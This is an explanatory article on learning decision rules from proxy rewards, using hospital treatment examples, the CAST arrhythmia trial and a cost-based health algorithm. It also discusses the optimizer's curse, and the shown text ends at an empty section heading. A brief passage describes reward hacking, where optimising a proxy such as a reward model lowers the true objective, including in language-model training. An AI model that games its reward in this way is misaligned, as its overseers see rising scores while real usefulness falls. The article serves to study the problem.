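# Learning from noisy or optimistic reward proxies

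## Learning a decision rule from recorded outcomes

A hospital that has treated some patients for a condition and left others untreated can use its records to decide whom to treat in future. The records contain what the doctors knew about each patient at admission, whether the patient received treatment, and a score for the outcome, such as a symptom rating thirty days later. A learning algorithm searches for the rule that would have produced the highest average score. Statisticians call the result an individualised treatment rule. The same procedure works on any log of past decisions that includes a score for each.

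That number is usually only a proxy for what the hospital cares about. A symptom rating at thirty days, for example, stands in for the patient's health over the following years, which nobody has measured. Suppose a drug masks symptoms without slowing the disease. Patients who took it will have ratings that are too high, the algorithm will recommend it too often, and the resulting rule will look better in the hospital's records than it really is. Research on learning from noisy or optimistic reward proxies studies when the gap between the proxy and the true outcome changes the rule a learner selects, and what the learner can do about it.

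### Terms and notation

Each record contains the patient's known characteristics X, the action taken A (1 for treatment, −1 for no treatment), and the recorded score R. This score is the proxy reward, which here ranges from 0 to 1, with higher being better. The decision maker wants the latent utility R* to be high but cannot observe it.

Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, list the usual reasons why the recorded outcome differs from the outcome of interest. Instruments measure with error. Trials record surrogate endpoints, such as a laboratory value in place of survival. Some outcomes occur too late to be recorded. A single score often combines several outcomes according to someone's preferences, which the patient may not share. Two patients with identical clinical results can need different treatments because they weigh the side effects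 differently.

A policy, or decision rule, d, maps what the hospital knows about a case to an action. Its value V(d) is the average proxy reward if the hospital applied the policy to the whole population, and V*(d) is the same average for the latent utility R*. Regret is the latent value of the best policy minus the latent value of the chosen policy. If the best policy would give patients an average latent utility of 0.70 and the hospital's policy gives them 0.62, the regret is 0.08. The hospital cannot compute this figure because it never observes R*.

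The last term is the propensity, π(a|x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x received action a. In a randomised trial, the design fixes it, often at 1/2. With ordinary hospital records, the analyst usually has to estimate it with a model, as *Contrast weighted learning for robust optimal treatment rule estimation* notes.

Developers of language models face a problem with the same structure. The prompt corresponds to the patient, the response to the treatment, and the language model is the policy. Because people cannot judge every response, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a sample of human judgements and use it to score the language model's responses. This score is the proxy reward, and the latent utility is whether the response is in fact correct and useful. Training then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The hospital's first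 statistical difficulty is missing outcomes, because it has a score only for the treatment each patient actually received. A reward model can score any response, including kinds that no human judge saw, but its errors on unfamiliar responses can make the latent utility fall while the score keeps rising.

Ishikawa and Tamano point out that choosing one treatment per patient is a special case of offline policy learning, in which the learner has a fixed log of past actions and gathers no new data. It is also a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees a case, takes one action and observes only that action's reward.

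### Estimating the value of a policy nobody followed

Raw averages are misleading because doctors do not assign treatments at random. Suppose 100 patients have a mild form of a disease and 100 have a severe form. Mild patients score 0.9 with treatment and 0.8 without it, while severe patients score 0.5 with treatment and 0.3 without it, so treatment helps both groups. The doctors treat 80 of the severe patients and only 20 of the mild ones, which seems a sensible use of a scarce drug. Treated patients then average 0.58 and untreated patients 0.70, so comparing the two averages makes the treatment look harmful.

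Inverse-propensity weighting repairs the comparison. The analyst divides each outcome by the probability of the action that preceded it. A mild patient who received treatment had a propensity of 0.2, so that record counts five times: once for the patient and four times for similar patients who went untreated. For the policy "treat everyone" the weighted average is

(20 × 0.9/0.2 + 80 × 0.5/0.8) / 200 = 0.70,

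and for "treat no one" it is

(80 × 0.8/0.8 + 20 × 0.3/0.2) / 200 = 0.55.

These are the averages that the hospital would have seen had it followed each policy for all 200 patients. The general formula is

V(d) = E[ R · 1{A = d(X)} / π(A|X) ],

where E denotes an average over the population and 1{A = d(X)} equals 1 if the recorded action agrees with the policy and 0 if it does not.

For patients of type x, the policy recommends the action a = d(x). Records with the other action contribute nothing. A fraction π(a|x) of these patients received a, and each of them contributes R/π(a|x). Multiplying the fraction by the average contribution cancels the propensity and leaves E[R | X = x, A = a], the average score among patients of type x who received a. Averaging over all types gives V(d), provided that the patients of each type who received the recommended action had the same average score as all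 patients of that type would have had under it.

Meeting that proviso requires assumptions. *An application of weighted support vector machines to individualized second-line therapy selection*, which concerns the choice between two classes of drug for Parkinson's disease after levodopa, lists the three that this literature relies on.

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that the patient would have had if a policy had assigned the same treatment. It fails if "treatment" covers several doses and the new policy would use a different one.
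- No unmeasured confounding: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment had nothing to do with how they would have fared. It fails if doctors withheld treatment from patients who looked frail and did not write the frailty down.
- Overlap, also called positivity: every type of patient had some chance of each action. If no patient over eighty ever received the drug, the records contain nothing about what the drug does at that age.

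Randomisation secures the second and third assumptions. In observational records, analysts have to argue for them, and near-failures of overlap are a problem even when the assumption holds, because a patient with a propensity of 0.02 gets a weight of 50 in the average. Ishikawa and Tamano therefore require every propensity to exceed some fixed positive number. Under their version of the assumptions, which covers the latent utility as well as the recorded reward, the same formula with R* in place of R gives V*(d). Hospitals cannot use this second formula because R* is never recorded.

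### From value to weighted classification

Even with the formula, the obvious way to find a good policy is still indirect. One fits a regression model that predicts the outcome from the patient's characteristics and the treatment, then recommends the treatment with the higher predicted outcome. The quality of the rule then depends on the quality of the regression. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) object in their lecture course *Precision Medicine* that this approach focuses on predicting outcomes accurately, when the hospital only needs to know which treatment is better.

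Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules Using Outcome Weighted Learning*, showed that maximising a treatment rule's value is equivalent to a classification problem in which each patient has a weight proportional to the outcome. This method, outcome-weighted learning (OWL), became the template for many later ones.

The equivalence takes one line of algebra. For any policy, a recorded action either agrees with the recommendation or does not, so

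E[ R · 1{A = d(X)} / π(A|X) ] + E[ R · 1{A ≠ d(X)} / π(A|X) ] = E[ R / π(A|X) ].

The right-hand side is the value of treating everyone plus the value of treating no one, so it does not depend on d. The first term on the left is V(d), so a policy that maximizes V(d) also minimizes the second term. That second term has the form of a classification error. The label is the treatment the patient received, the inputs are the patient's characteristics, and each mistake is weighted by R/π(A|X).

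A classifier trained to imitate past treatment decisions can improve on them because the weights make the penalty larger for departing from treatments that were followed by good outcomes. Consider a group of similar patients in a trial, some treated and some not. Any single recommendation for the group will differ from what some of them received. The total penalty is smaller if those are the patients who did badly.

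For a sample of n patients, the quantity to minimise is

(1/n) Σ rᵢ / π(aᵢ|xᵢ) · 1{d(xᵢ) ≠ aᵢ}.

Minimising this exactly is in general an NP-hard problem, one for which no known algorithm stays fast as the data grow. Small, gradual improvements are also difficult. Suppose the policy recommends treatment when a score f(x) is positive. The penalty for each patient, known as the 0-1 loss, jumps between 0 and the full weight as f(x) crosses zero and is flat everywhere else, so an algorithm that adjusts f in small steps has no slope to follow.

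OWL therefore replaces the 0-1 loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − a·f(x)). This loss is zero when the score has the same sign as the recorded action and a magnitude of at least 1, and it increases linearly as a·f(x) falls below 1. The hinge loss is convex, and so is a sum of hinge losses with nonnegative weights, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum. OWL adds a penalty λ‖f‖² on the complexity of f and minimises the total. The result is a support vector machine classifier with a separate weight for each patient. Well-developed software exists for fitting support vector machines, and with a kernel it can also fit curved boundaries between the patients to treat and the patients to leave alone.

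Swapping the loss raises the worry that the learner will now find the best answer to a different question. A small calculation removes it. Take a type of patient whose average score is 0.9 with treatment and 0.5 without. If f assigns this type a score p between −1 and 1, the expected weighted hinge loss is

0.9(1 − p) + 0.5(1 + p) = 1.4 − 0.4p.

The loss reaches its minimum of 1.0 at p = 1, where the positive sign correctly recommends treatment. Without recommending treatment, the lowest possible loss is 1.4, at p = 0. The difference of 0.4 is exactly the reward that such a patient loses under the wrong action. The same argument holds for every type, so minimizing the hinge loss gives the best rule, a property statisticians call Fisher consistency. A score function whose hinge loss is within 0.01 of the minimum also yields a policy whose value V is within 0.01 of the best.

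*A General Theory of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Wang, 2026) shows that, with two treatments, a loss is valid for OWL exactly when it is valid for ordinary classification. A convex loss is valid exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all meet this condition, but for the logistic and exponential losses the bound on lost value is less direct and requires bounded rewards. Wang also shows that, under conditions on the smoothness of the target function or on how the data behave near the decision boundary, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) for convex losses and n^(−1/3) for bounded nonconvex ones.

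The comparison between losses assumes that f can be any function. If the hospital requires a linear rule, the linear function with the lowest hinge loss may not give the linear rule with the highest value. Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015) also prove, in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules*, that without some conditions on the data, any method for learning treatment rules may converge arbitrarily slowly.

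### Four patients, and the wrong answer

The guarantees above apply to large samples. In small samples, OWL can fail for a reason unrelated to the choice of loss.

Four patients have identical characteristics, and a coin flip decided whether each was treated, so every propensity is 1/2. The three untreated patients each scored 0.5, and the treated patient scored 0.9. We assume these scores are typical, so treatment raises the score of any patient of this type by 0.4. Because the four are indistinguishable, a policy must recommend the same action for all of them.

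Each untreated patient has a weight of 0.5/0.5 = 1.0, so the total weight for "do not treat" is 3.0. The only treated patient has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the total for "treat" is 1.8. OWL therefore selects "do not treat", the worse action. Using the hinge loss leads to the same choice.

| | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received the action | 1 | 3 |
| Average recorded outcome | 0.9 | 0.5 |
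| Total OWL weight | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Treatment matching factor | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total weight after subtracting 0.6 from each outcome | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The error comes from the coin flips, which would put two patients in each arm on average but here left three of the four untreated. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each record as two patients, so the three untreated patients count as six and the treated one as two, in a sample of four. Zhou and colleagues measure this distortion with what they call the treatment matching factor, the sample average of 1{A = d(X)}/π(A|X). In the whole population this average is 1 for every policy, but in the example it is 0.5 for "treat" and 1.5 for "do not treat". Dividing each policy's estimated value (1.8/4 = 0.45 and 3.0/4 = 0.75) by its factor gives 0.9 and 0.5, which are the correct values and rank the policies correctly.

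Adding a constant c to every outcome can also change OWL's choice, even though in the population it raises the value of every policy by c and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the four records, the total for "do not treat" becomes 3.0 + 6c and the total for "treat" becomes 1.8 + 2c. If the hospital had scored all patients 0.4 lower, the totals would be 0.6 and 1.0, and OWL would recommend treatment. If it had scored them 10 points higher, the totals would be 63 and 21.8, a ratio of nearly three to one that mostly reflects how many patients received each action. Zhou and colleagues also note that with a very large constant, the weights become almost equal and the outcomes have almost no effect on the choice.

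With four patients of this type and a fair coin, OWL recommends against treatment whenever three or four of them go untreated, which has a probability of 5/16. With a hundred such patients, at least 65 would have to go untreated, and the probability is below 1 in 500. But a flexible rule in effect divides the patients into many small groups and decides for each group separately. Because the weights are positive, the rule then scores higher by matching the coin's assignments in each group. Kosorok, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, and his colleagues list this among OWL's limitations.

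### Weighting by residuals

Subtracting a suitable constant from the outcomes can help. The mean outcome of the four patients is 0.6. Subtracting it gives each untreated patient a residual of −0.1 and a weight of −0.2, and the treated patient a residual of 0.3 and a weight of 0.6. "Treat" now has a total weight of 0.6 and "do not treat" has −0.6, so the choice reverses. In this example, subtracting the mean gives the correct choice for any split of the patients with at least one in each arm, because the mean always lies between the untreated outcome of 0.5 and the treated outcome of 0.9.

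Residual weighted learning, developed by Zhou and colleagues, accounts for differences between patients by subtracting a baseline g(X) instead of one constant. The baseline depends on the patient's characteristics but not on the treatment. Zhou and colleagues prove that subtracting any such baseline lowers the value of every policy by the average of g(X), so it cannot change which policy is best in the population. A poor baseline only reduces precision in small samples. They prefer the midpoint between the patient's expected outcomes with and without treatment, which a weighted regression can estimate without modelling the treatment's effect.

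An example from the paper shows the benefit. The average outcome is 3X + X·A, where A is 1 with treatment and −1 without. A patient with X = 2 can expect 8 with treatment and 4 without, and a patient with X = 0.5 can expect 2 and 1. Suppose the first patient is untreated and has an outcome of 4, while the second is treated and has an outcome of 2. OWL gives the first record twice as much weight towards "do not treat" as it gives the second towards "treat", even though 4 is a bad result for the first patient and 2 is a good one for the second. Subtracting 3X leaves residuals of −2 and 0.5, and both records now favour treatment.

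A negative weight makes the hinge loss harder to minimise, because the loss is no longer convex and can fall without limit. Zhou and colleagues instead use a smoothed ramp loss, which levels off at both ends, and minimise it through a series of convex approximations that may stop at a local minimum. *Augmented Outcome-weighted Learning for Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2017) keeps the hinge loss convex by making each negative weight positive and switching that patient's treatment label. This does not change how policies rank, because a penalty of −0.2 for disagreeing with "do not treat" ranks them exactly as a penalty of +0.2 for disagreeing with "treat" does. In the four-patient example, each of the three untreated patients then counts slightly in favour of treatment.

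### What the variants leave alone

A later method, *efficient augmentation and relaxation learning* (EARL), addresses observational records, where the propensity must be estimated. It combines a propensity model with an outcome model and, according to Kosorok and colleagues, finds the best rule in large samples if at least one of the two models is correct. Its developers applied it to a registry of patients with Crohn's disease and colitis to learn whether to start treatment gradually or aggressively. The estimated rule gave a disease activity score (lower is better) of 1.75 after two years, compared with 2.24 in the observed data.

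Yazzourh and Freeman (2024), in *Bayesian Outcome Weighted Learning*, estimate uncertainty about the decision rule by treating the OWL objective as if it came from a probability model. They take the exponential of its negative, combine it with a prior distribution over the rule's coefficients, and draw samples from the result. This gives the hospital a spread of plausible rules instead of a single one, so it can see which patients' recommendations are uncertain. The method assumes that the recorded rewards are correct, so if they are wrong, more records will narrow the spread around the wrong rule.

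All these methods assume that the recorded reward is the right thing to maximize. The registry result is an improvement in a recorded activity score, and whether the patients were better off depends on how closely that score follows what matters to them. The theorems are limited in the same way, since Fisher consistency, the bounds on lost value and the rates of convergence all concern V, the value of the recorded reward. Ishikawa and Tamano observe that OWL's successors have become more robust to outliers, more efficient or easier to compute, but still largely take the observed reward as the target. Their own method replaces each reward with a guaranteed lower one.

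In the example of the four patients, this premise can lead to the wrong recommendation. Suppose the clinicians rated the treated patient generously, recording 0.9 when the latent utility of treatment is 0.4, while the untreated patients' 0.5 is accurate. Withholding treatment is then the better action. Residual weighting removes the effect of chance in who was treated, but it still recommends treatment, with a regret of 0.1 per patient. A thousand more records with the same generous ratings would lead to the same recommendation.

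## Random error and optimism in the reward

In the last example, the clinicians rated the treated patient 0.5 too high and the untreated patients accurately. The recommendation was wrong because the error differed between the two actions. If the clinicians had also rated the untreated patients 0.5 too high, the recommendation would have been right even though every score was wrong.

Let b(x, a) be the average error for patients of type x who received action a:

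b(x, a) = E[ R − R* | X = x, A = a ].

Subtracting the formula for V*(d) from the formula for V(d) gives

V(d) − V*(d) = E[ (R − R*) · 1{A = d(X)} / π(A|X) ] = E[ b(X, d(X)) ],

where the propensity cancels as it did in the derivation of V(d). A policy therefore looks better than it is by the average error on the actions it recommends.

### Noise, uniform optimism and policy-dependent error

Suppose first that the error averages zero for every type of patient and every action, as it might with an imprecise but unbiased instrument. Then b(x, a) = 0 everywhere and V(d) = V*(d) for every policy. The hospital loses only precision. If the noise has variance σ² and is uncorrelated with the latent utility, it adds σ²/π to the variance of each weighted outcome. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a propensity of 1/2, that is 0.08 per record. Over 800 records, the noise alone gives the estimated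 value a standard deviation of 0.01, and four times as many records would halve it. (In a small sample, the policy with the highest estimate may owe its rank to lucky noise, which is the subject of the next section.)

The average error has to be zero for each action separately. In a trial that assigns treatment by coin flip, errors of +0.1 for treated patients and −0.1 for untreated ones average to zero overall, but they add 0.2 to the apparent effect of treatment.

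Now suppose the score is too high by the same amount c whatever the action. Then V(d) = V*(d) + c for every policy d, so the policies stay in the same order. The order also stays the same if the amount varies with the type of patient, like the baseline in residual weighting, as long as it is the same under both actions. Uniform optimism still matters when the hospital compares the programme with some other use of the money, because it will overestimate the programme's value.

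A rater who is equally generous to everyone can also inflate some scores more than others when the scale has a maximum. Suppose half the treated patients have a latent utility of 1.0 and half 0.5, while every untreated patient has 0.7. Treatment is better on average, by 0.75 to 0.70. If the rater adds 0.3 to every score but cannot go above 1.0, the recorded averages are 0.9 for treated patients and 1.0 for untreated ones, so treatment appears worse.

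Error is policy-dependent when its average depends on the action, because different policies then accumulate different amounts of it. Let τ*(x) be the effect of treatment on the latent utility of patients of type x, and let δ(x) = b(x, 1) − b(x, −1) be the difference in average error between treating and not treating them. The effect of treatment on the proxy is then τ*(x) + δ(x). With unlimited data, a learner that can choose any policy recommends treatment when this sum is positive, although it should do so when τ*(x) is positive. The recommendation is wrong only if δ(x) has the opposite sign to τ*(x) and is larger in size. With unlimited data, policy-dependent error is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a wrong recommendation.

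Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, prove an equivalent result. Leaving aside patients for whom treatment makes no difference, the rule that is best for a surrogate is also best for the real outcome exactly when treatment affects both in the same direction for every type of patient. Where the directions differ, each patient loses the full size of the effect on the real outcome:

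regret = E[ |τ*(X)| · 1{the two effects differ in sign} ].

Two policies with nearly equal recorded values can thus have very different latent values. Ishikawa and Tamano point out that one of them may recommend treatment much more often in the cases where the recorded reward is a poor guide.

### Two groups of patients

Half of a hospital's patients are at low risk and half at high risk. Low-risk patients have an average latent utility of 0.70 with treatment and 0.60 without. High-risk patients have 0.50 with treatment and 0.60 without, so treatment harms them. The recorded score is accurate except for treated high-risk patients, whose utility it overstates by 0.20, recording 0.70 instead of 0.50.

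| Policy | Value by the proxy, V | Latent value, V* |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Treat low-risk patients only | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Treat high-risk patients only | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Treat no one | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A learner that maximises the proxy treats every patient. This policy has an estimated value of 0.70 but a true value of 0.60. The best policy has a true value of 0.65, so the regret is 0.05. Treating no one would also give 0.60, so the apparent gain of 0.10 from treating everyone is entirely error.

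The regret jumps when the error becomes large enough to change the hospital's choice. Treatment lowers the latent utility of high-risk patients by 0.10, so an overstatement of 0.09 would inflate the value of "treat everyone" without changing the choice. An overstatement of 0.11 would cause the full regret of 0.05, and larger overstatements would not increase it. The regret also depends on which patients the error affects. If the proxy overstated the treated low-risk patients by 0.20 and were accurate for everyone else, the hospital would still choose the best policy.

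More data makes the hospital more likely to choose wrongly. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 around their averages. With eight high-risk patients in each arm, the untreated patients average higher about 16% of the time, and the hospital then makes the right decision by luck. With fifty in each arm, this happens about 0.6% of the time.

A better algorithm would not help either. Suppose a second hospital has accurate scores, and treatment there really gives high-risk patients 0.70. Its records would have exactly the same distribution as the first hospital's, so no method that uses only the records can distinguish the two. Yet the best policy is to treat everyone at the second hospital and only low-risk patients at the first. To choose the right policy, the hospital needs outside information about how the score relates to the latent utility.

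### Where the error comes from

Each of the usual sources of error can produce any of these patterns, so we can't tell from the source alone whether the policy is safe.

Measurement error is the clearest case. A blood-pressure cuff that randomly reads a little high or low adds noise, and one that always reads 5 points low adds uniform optimism, since lower is better. A doctor who knows which patients received the new drug and hopes it works may rate those patients higher, which makes the error depend on the action.

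For yes-or-no outcomes, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, give a model in which the error rates can differ by treatment. Let p*ₐ be the true probability of a bad outcome, such as a heart attack, under action a. Let αₐ be the share of false alarms among patients without the outcome, and βₐ the share of missed cases among patients with it. The recorded probability is

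pₐ = (1 − βₐ) · p*ₐ + αₐ · (1 − p*ₐ).

If both actions have the same error rates, the recorded effect of treatment is the true effect multiplied by 1 − α − β, where α and β are the rates of false alarms and missed cases. With 20% false alarms and 20% missed cases, the effect shrinks to 60% of its true size but keeps its sign, so the best policy stays the same. If the error rates differ between actions, the recorded effect can have the wrong sign. In an example from the paper, a patient outside a care programme has a heart attack that no doctor diagnoses. In the programme, the patient would have avoided the attack, but a doctor would have diagnosed one by mistake. The programme helps this patient but appears harmful when judged by the diagnoses.

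Delayed outcomes cause error when harms and benefits arrive at different times. A score taken at thirty days overrates a drug that works quickly and causes damage later, and underrates an operation with a painful recovery. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem in online advertising, where platforms use clicks or visits to choose whom to show an advertisement because purchases come too late.

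An analyst can also introduce error by merging several accurate measurements into one score. Suppose treated patients average 0.9 for symptom relief and 0.4 for freedom from side effects, while untreated patients average 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who gives symptom relief 80% of the weight records 0.80 for treatment and 0.64 for no treatment. A patient who cares equally about both outcomes would give treatment 0.65 and no treatment 0.70. For that patient, the analyst's score is 0.15 too high for treatment and 0.06 too low for no treatment, even though the measurements were accurate.

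A surrogate endpoint is reliable only if the treatment changes the surrogate and the outcome together. A marker can predict the outcome well in untreated patients, but a drug can still change the marker through a mechanism that leaves the outcome unchanged or makes it worse. Cardiologists learned this from a large randomised trial in the late 1980s.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These survivors have a higher risk of sudden death, and several drugs suppress the extra beats. According to the trial's registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year, about half of them suddenly. Earlier trials of such drugs had shown no clear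 benefit, but most were small. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a pilot study of 500 patients, which showed that doctors could recruit suitable patients and adjust their doses, but it was too small to measure any effect on deaths.

The full trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres. Its investigators first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to see whether any suppressed the extra beats. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 (75%). Only these patients were then randomised to receive either the active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore scored well on the proxy while taking one of the drugs.

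The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Among patients assigned to encainide or flecainide, 56 of 730 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, the events the drugs should have prevented, were 3.6 times as common on the drugs. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. In the final analysis, according to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died. The trial continued with moricizine until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

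If the proxy is suppression of the extra beats and the latent utility is survival, a rule that gave the drugs to all such patients would score very well on the proxy but cause about 4.7 extra deaths per hundred patients over ten months. More records of the same kind might not have exposed the problem. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), an article on the interim results, notes that drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide, with no indication of the danger. CAST revealed the danger with about 730 patients on the drugs because it compared them with a randomised placebo group and counted deaths.

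The trial randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, and the preliminary report leaves open whether the results apply to other patients who might take these drugs. But the patients in the trial were those for whom the proxy most strongly supported treatment.

### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and coordinated care to patients with complex needs. Places in these programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for health need.

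Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but it did not predict need equally well. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care and to differences in how patients and the health system interact.

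Suppose the reward is zero for leaving a patient out of the programme and the predicted cost for enrolling one. The error then affects only the reward for enrolling, making it lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same level of need. If cost had understated everyone's need by the same amount, the top 3% would have been the same people. Instead, the error moved sicker Black patients below the cut-off and healthier White patients above it. The researchers simulated a correction by exchanging such pairs until patients at the margin were equally sick, and the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

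The researchers also trained new algorithms on the same data to predict different targets. The highest-ranked group was 14.1% Black when the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the training method and inputs the same, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

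This evidence shows who was sick, which is not quite the same as who would have benefited from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems simply assume that patients with the greatest needs gain most from it. The number of chronic conditions is thus a better but still imperfect proxy for the hospital's aim.

This assumption matters more because places are limited. Xu and colleagues show that when a programme cannot treat everyone, a proxy must do more than get the direction of every effect right. Suppose treatment raises the proxy by 2 in one group of patients and 3 in a second group of the same size, but raises the real outcome by 2 in the first and 1 in the second. A hospital that has room for half the patients and follows the proxy would treat the second group, for an average gain of 0.5 per person across both groups. Choosing patients at random would gain 0.75, and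 treating the first group would gain 1.0.

Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed the cost proxy and found that its errors also differed by enrolment. Among patients without high need, cost wrongly indicated high need for 64% of those enrolled and 37% of those not enrolled. Among patients with high need, it missed 13% of those enrolled and 39% of those not enrolled. One likely reason is that enrolled patients receive closer supervision, which raises their costs.

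Errors of this size could hide any benefit. If the programme worked so well that no enrolled patient had high need, cost would still indicate high need for 64% of them. If every patient outside the programme had high need, cost would indicate it for only 61% of them. A learner that used these records to reduce apparent need would therefore never enrol anyone. This calculation assumes that enrolment itself causes the difference in error rates, but enrolled patients were sicker to begin with, which may explain part of the difference.

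### Is a highly correlated proxy safe to maximise?

The two-group example shows why a correlation between a proxy and its target is not enough to justify the proxy. Developers often defend proxies with such correlations. Obermeyer and colleagues describe health costs and health needs as "highly correlated", and extra heartbeats did predict sudden death.

So far, the example has given only averages. Suppose that within each group, with or without treatment, half the patients do 0.3 better than average and half do 0.3 worse, and that the score records these differences exactly. If a coin flip decides who receives treatment, the correlation between the proxy and the latent utility is

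0.09 / √(0.095 × 0.0925) = 0.96.

The averages are the same as before, so maximising the proxy still means treating everyone, with the same regret of 0.05.

The 0.09 in the numerator is the variance from individual differences, which both measures share. Risk group and treatment add 0.005 to the variance of the latent utility and 0.0025 to that of the proxy, but nothing to their covariance. Without the individual differences, which no treatment decision can change, the correlation would be zero.

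In an example from Xu and colleagues, treatment raises the surrogate by 1 and lowers the outcome by 1 for every patient, while a background characteristic of strength k raises both. The correlation between surrogate and outcome is (k² − 1)/(k² + 5), which is 0.94 at k = 10 and approaches 1 as k grows. Yet the rule that maximises the surrogate harms every patient. The arrhythmia trial fits this pattern if the severity of heart disease caused both the extra beats and the deaths, although the trial did not test that explanation.

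A second weakness is that people measure the correlation on past behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking, the term in AI research for a policy that does well by the proxy and badly by the true objective. The paper calls a reward function a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations and actions that arise under some base policy, such as current practice. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drove roughly as people do. Training a policy to maximise average speed broke the correlation and made commutes longer than under the base policy. The researchers found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and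 blood-glucose management, and in training a language model with a reward model.

Reward hacking can occur at the hospital even if the correlation stays high. Suppose its doctors have been cautious, treating half the low-risk patients but only one in ten of the high-risk ones. Cases with inflated scores are therefore rare, and the correlation in the records is 0.99. The doctors' practice has a proxy value of 0.63 and a latent value of 0.62. The learner replaces it with "treat everyone", which raises the proxy value to 0.70 but lowers the latent value to 0.60. Among the patients treated under the new policy, the correlation is still 0.95.

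## What happens to errors when the highest score is chosen

With unlimited data, errors that average zero for every action would not change how the policies rank. But a learner has only estimates from a limited number of records, and it keeps the policy with the highest estimate. That estimate is usually high partly because the policy is good and partly because its error happened to be positive. The highest estimate is therefore too high on average, even when each policy's estimate is unbiased.

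### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the tendency of the highest score to overestimate the value of the chosen option. In their simplest illustration, three options all have a true value of zero, and each score adds an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each score averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a decision maker who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

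A short argument shows that the disappointment can never be negative on average. Let b be the option with the highest latent utility and c the one that the learner chooses. The chosen option has the highest score, so its score is at least as high as b's. Because the scores are unbiased, b's score averages b's latent utility, and no choice can have a higher latent utility than b. Hence

E[R_c] ≥ R*_b ≥ E[R*_c].

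The expected disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen option's score exceeds its true value. It grows slowly with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error for 3 options, about 2.0 for 30 and 3.2 for 1,000.

The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options whose latent utilities are equally spaced. If the gap between neighbours is one standard deviation of the error, the best option has the highest score 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. With a gap of two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. A mistake in the original paper's simulation had put the disappointment at only 0.22 and 0.05, so the curse fades more slowly than it first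 appeared to.

Suppose a hospital compares 100 equally good policies, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same as the noise from 800 records in the earlier example. The policy with the highest estimate will look about 0.025 better than it is. In practice the overestimate is smaller, because estimates from the same records share part of their error, and the shared part does not affect which policy scores highest.

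Many small choices can produce an overestimate just as one large choice can. Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) considers a decision tree that sorts cases into groups and takes whichever of two actions looks better for each group. Suppose both actions are worth 0.60 in every group, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.2, and a hospital has four patients per action in each group. Each average then has a standard error of 0.1, and the higher of the two is 0.656 on average. The hospital would expect its rule to achieve 0.656 but would get 0.60. With more groups of the same size, the overestimate would be more certain to be close to 0.056. Flexible treatment rules have the same problem because they also decide group by group.

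Gelman stresses that the curse affects the estimate of the value, not the decision. The hospital in this example loses nothing by its choices, because the two actions are equally good. But as with uniform optimism, the overestimate matters when the hospital compares the programme with other uses of the money.

### How much of a high score is real

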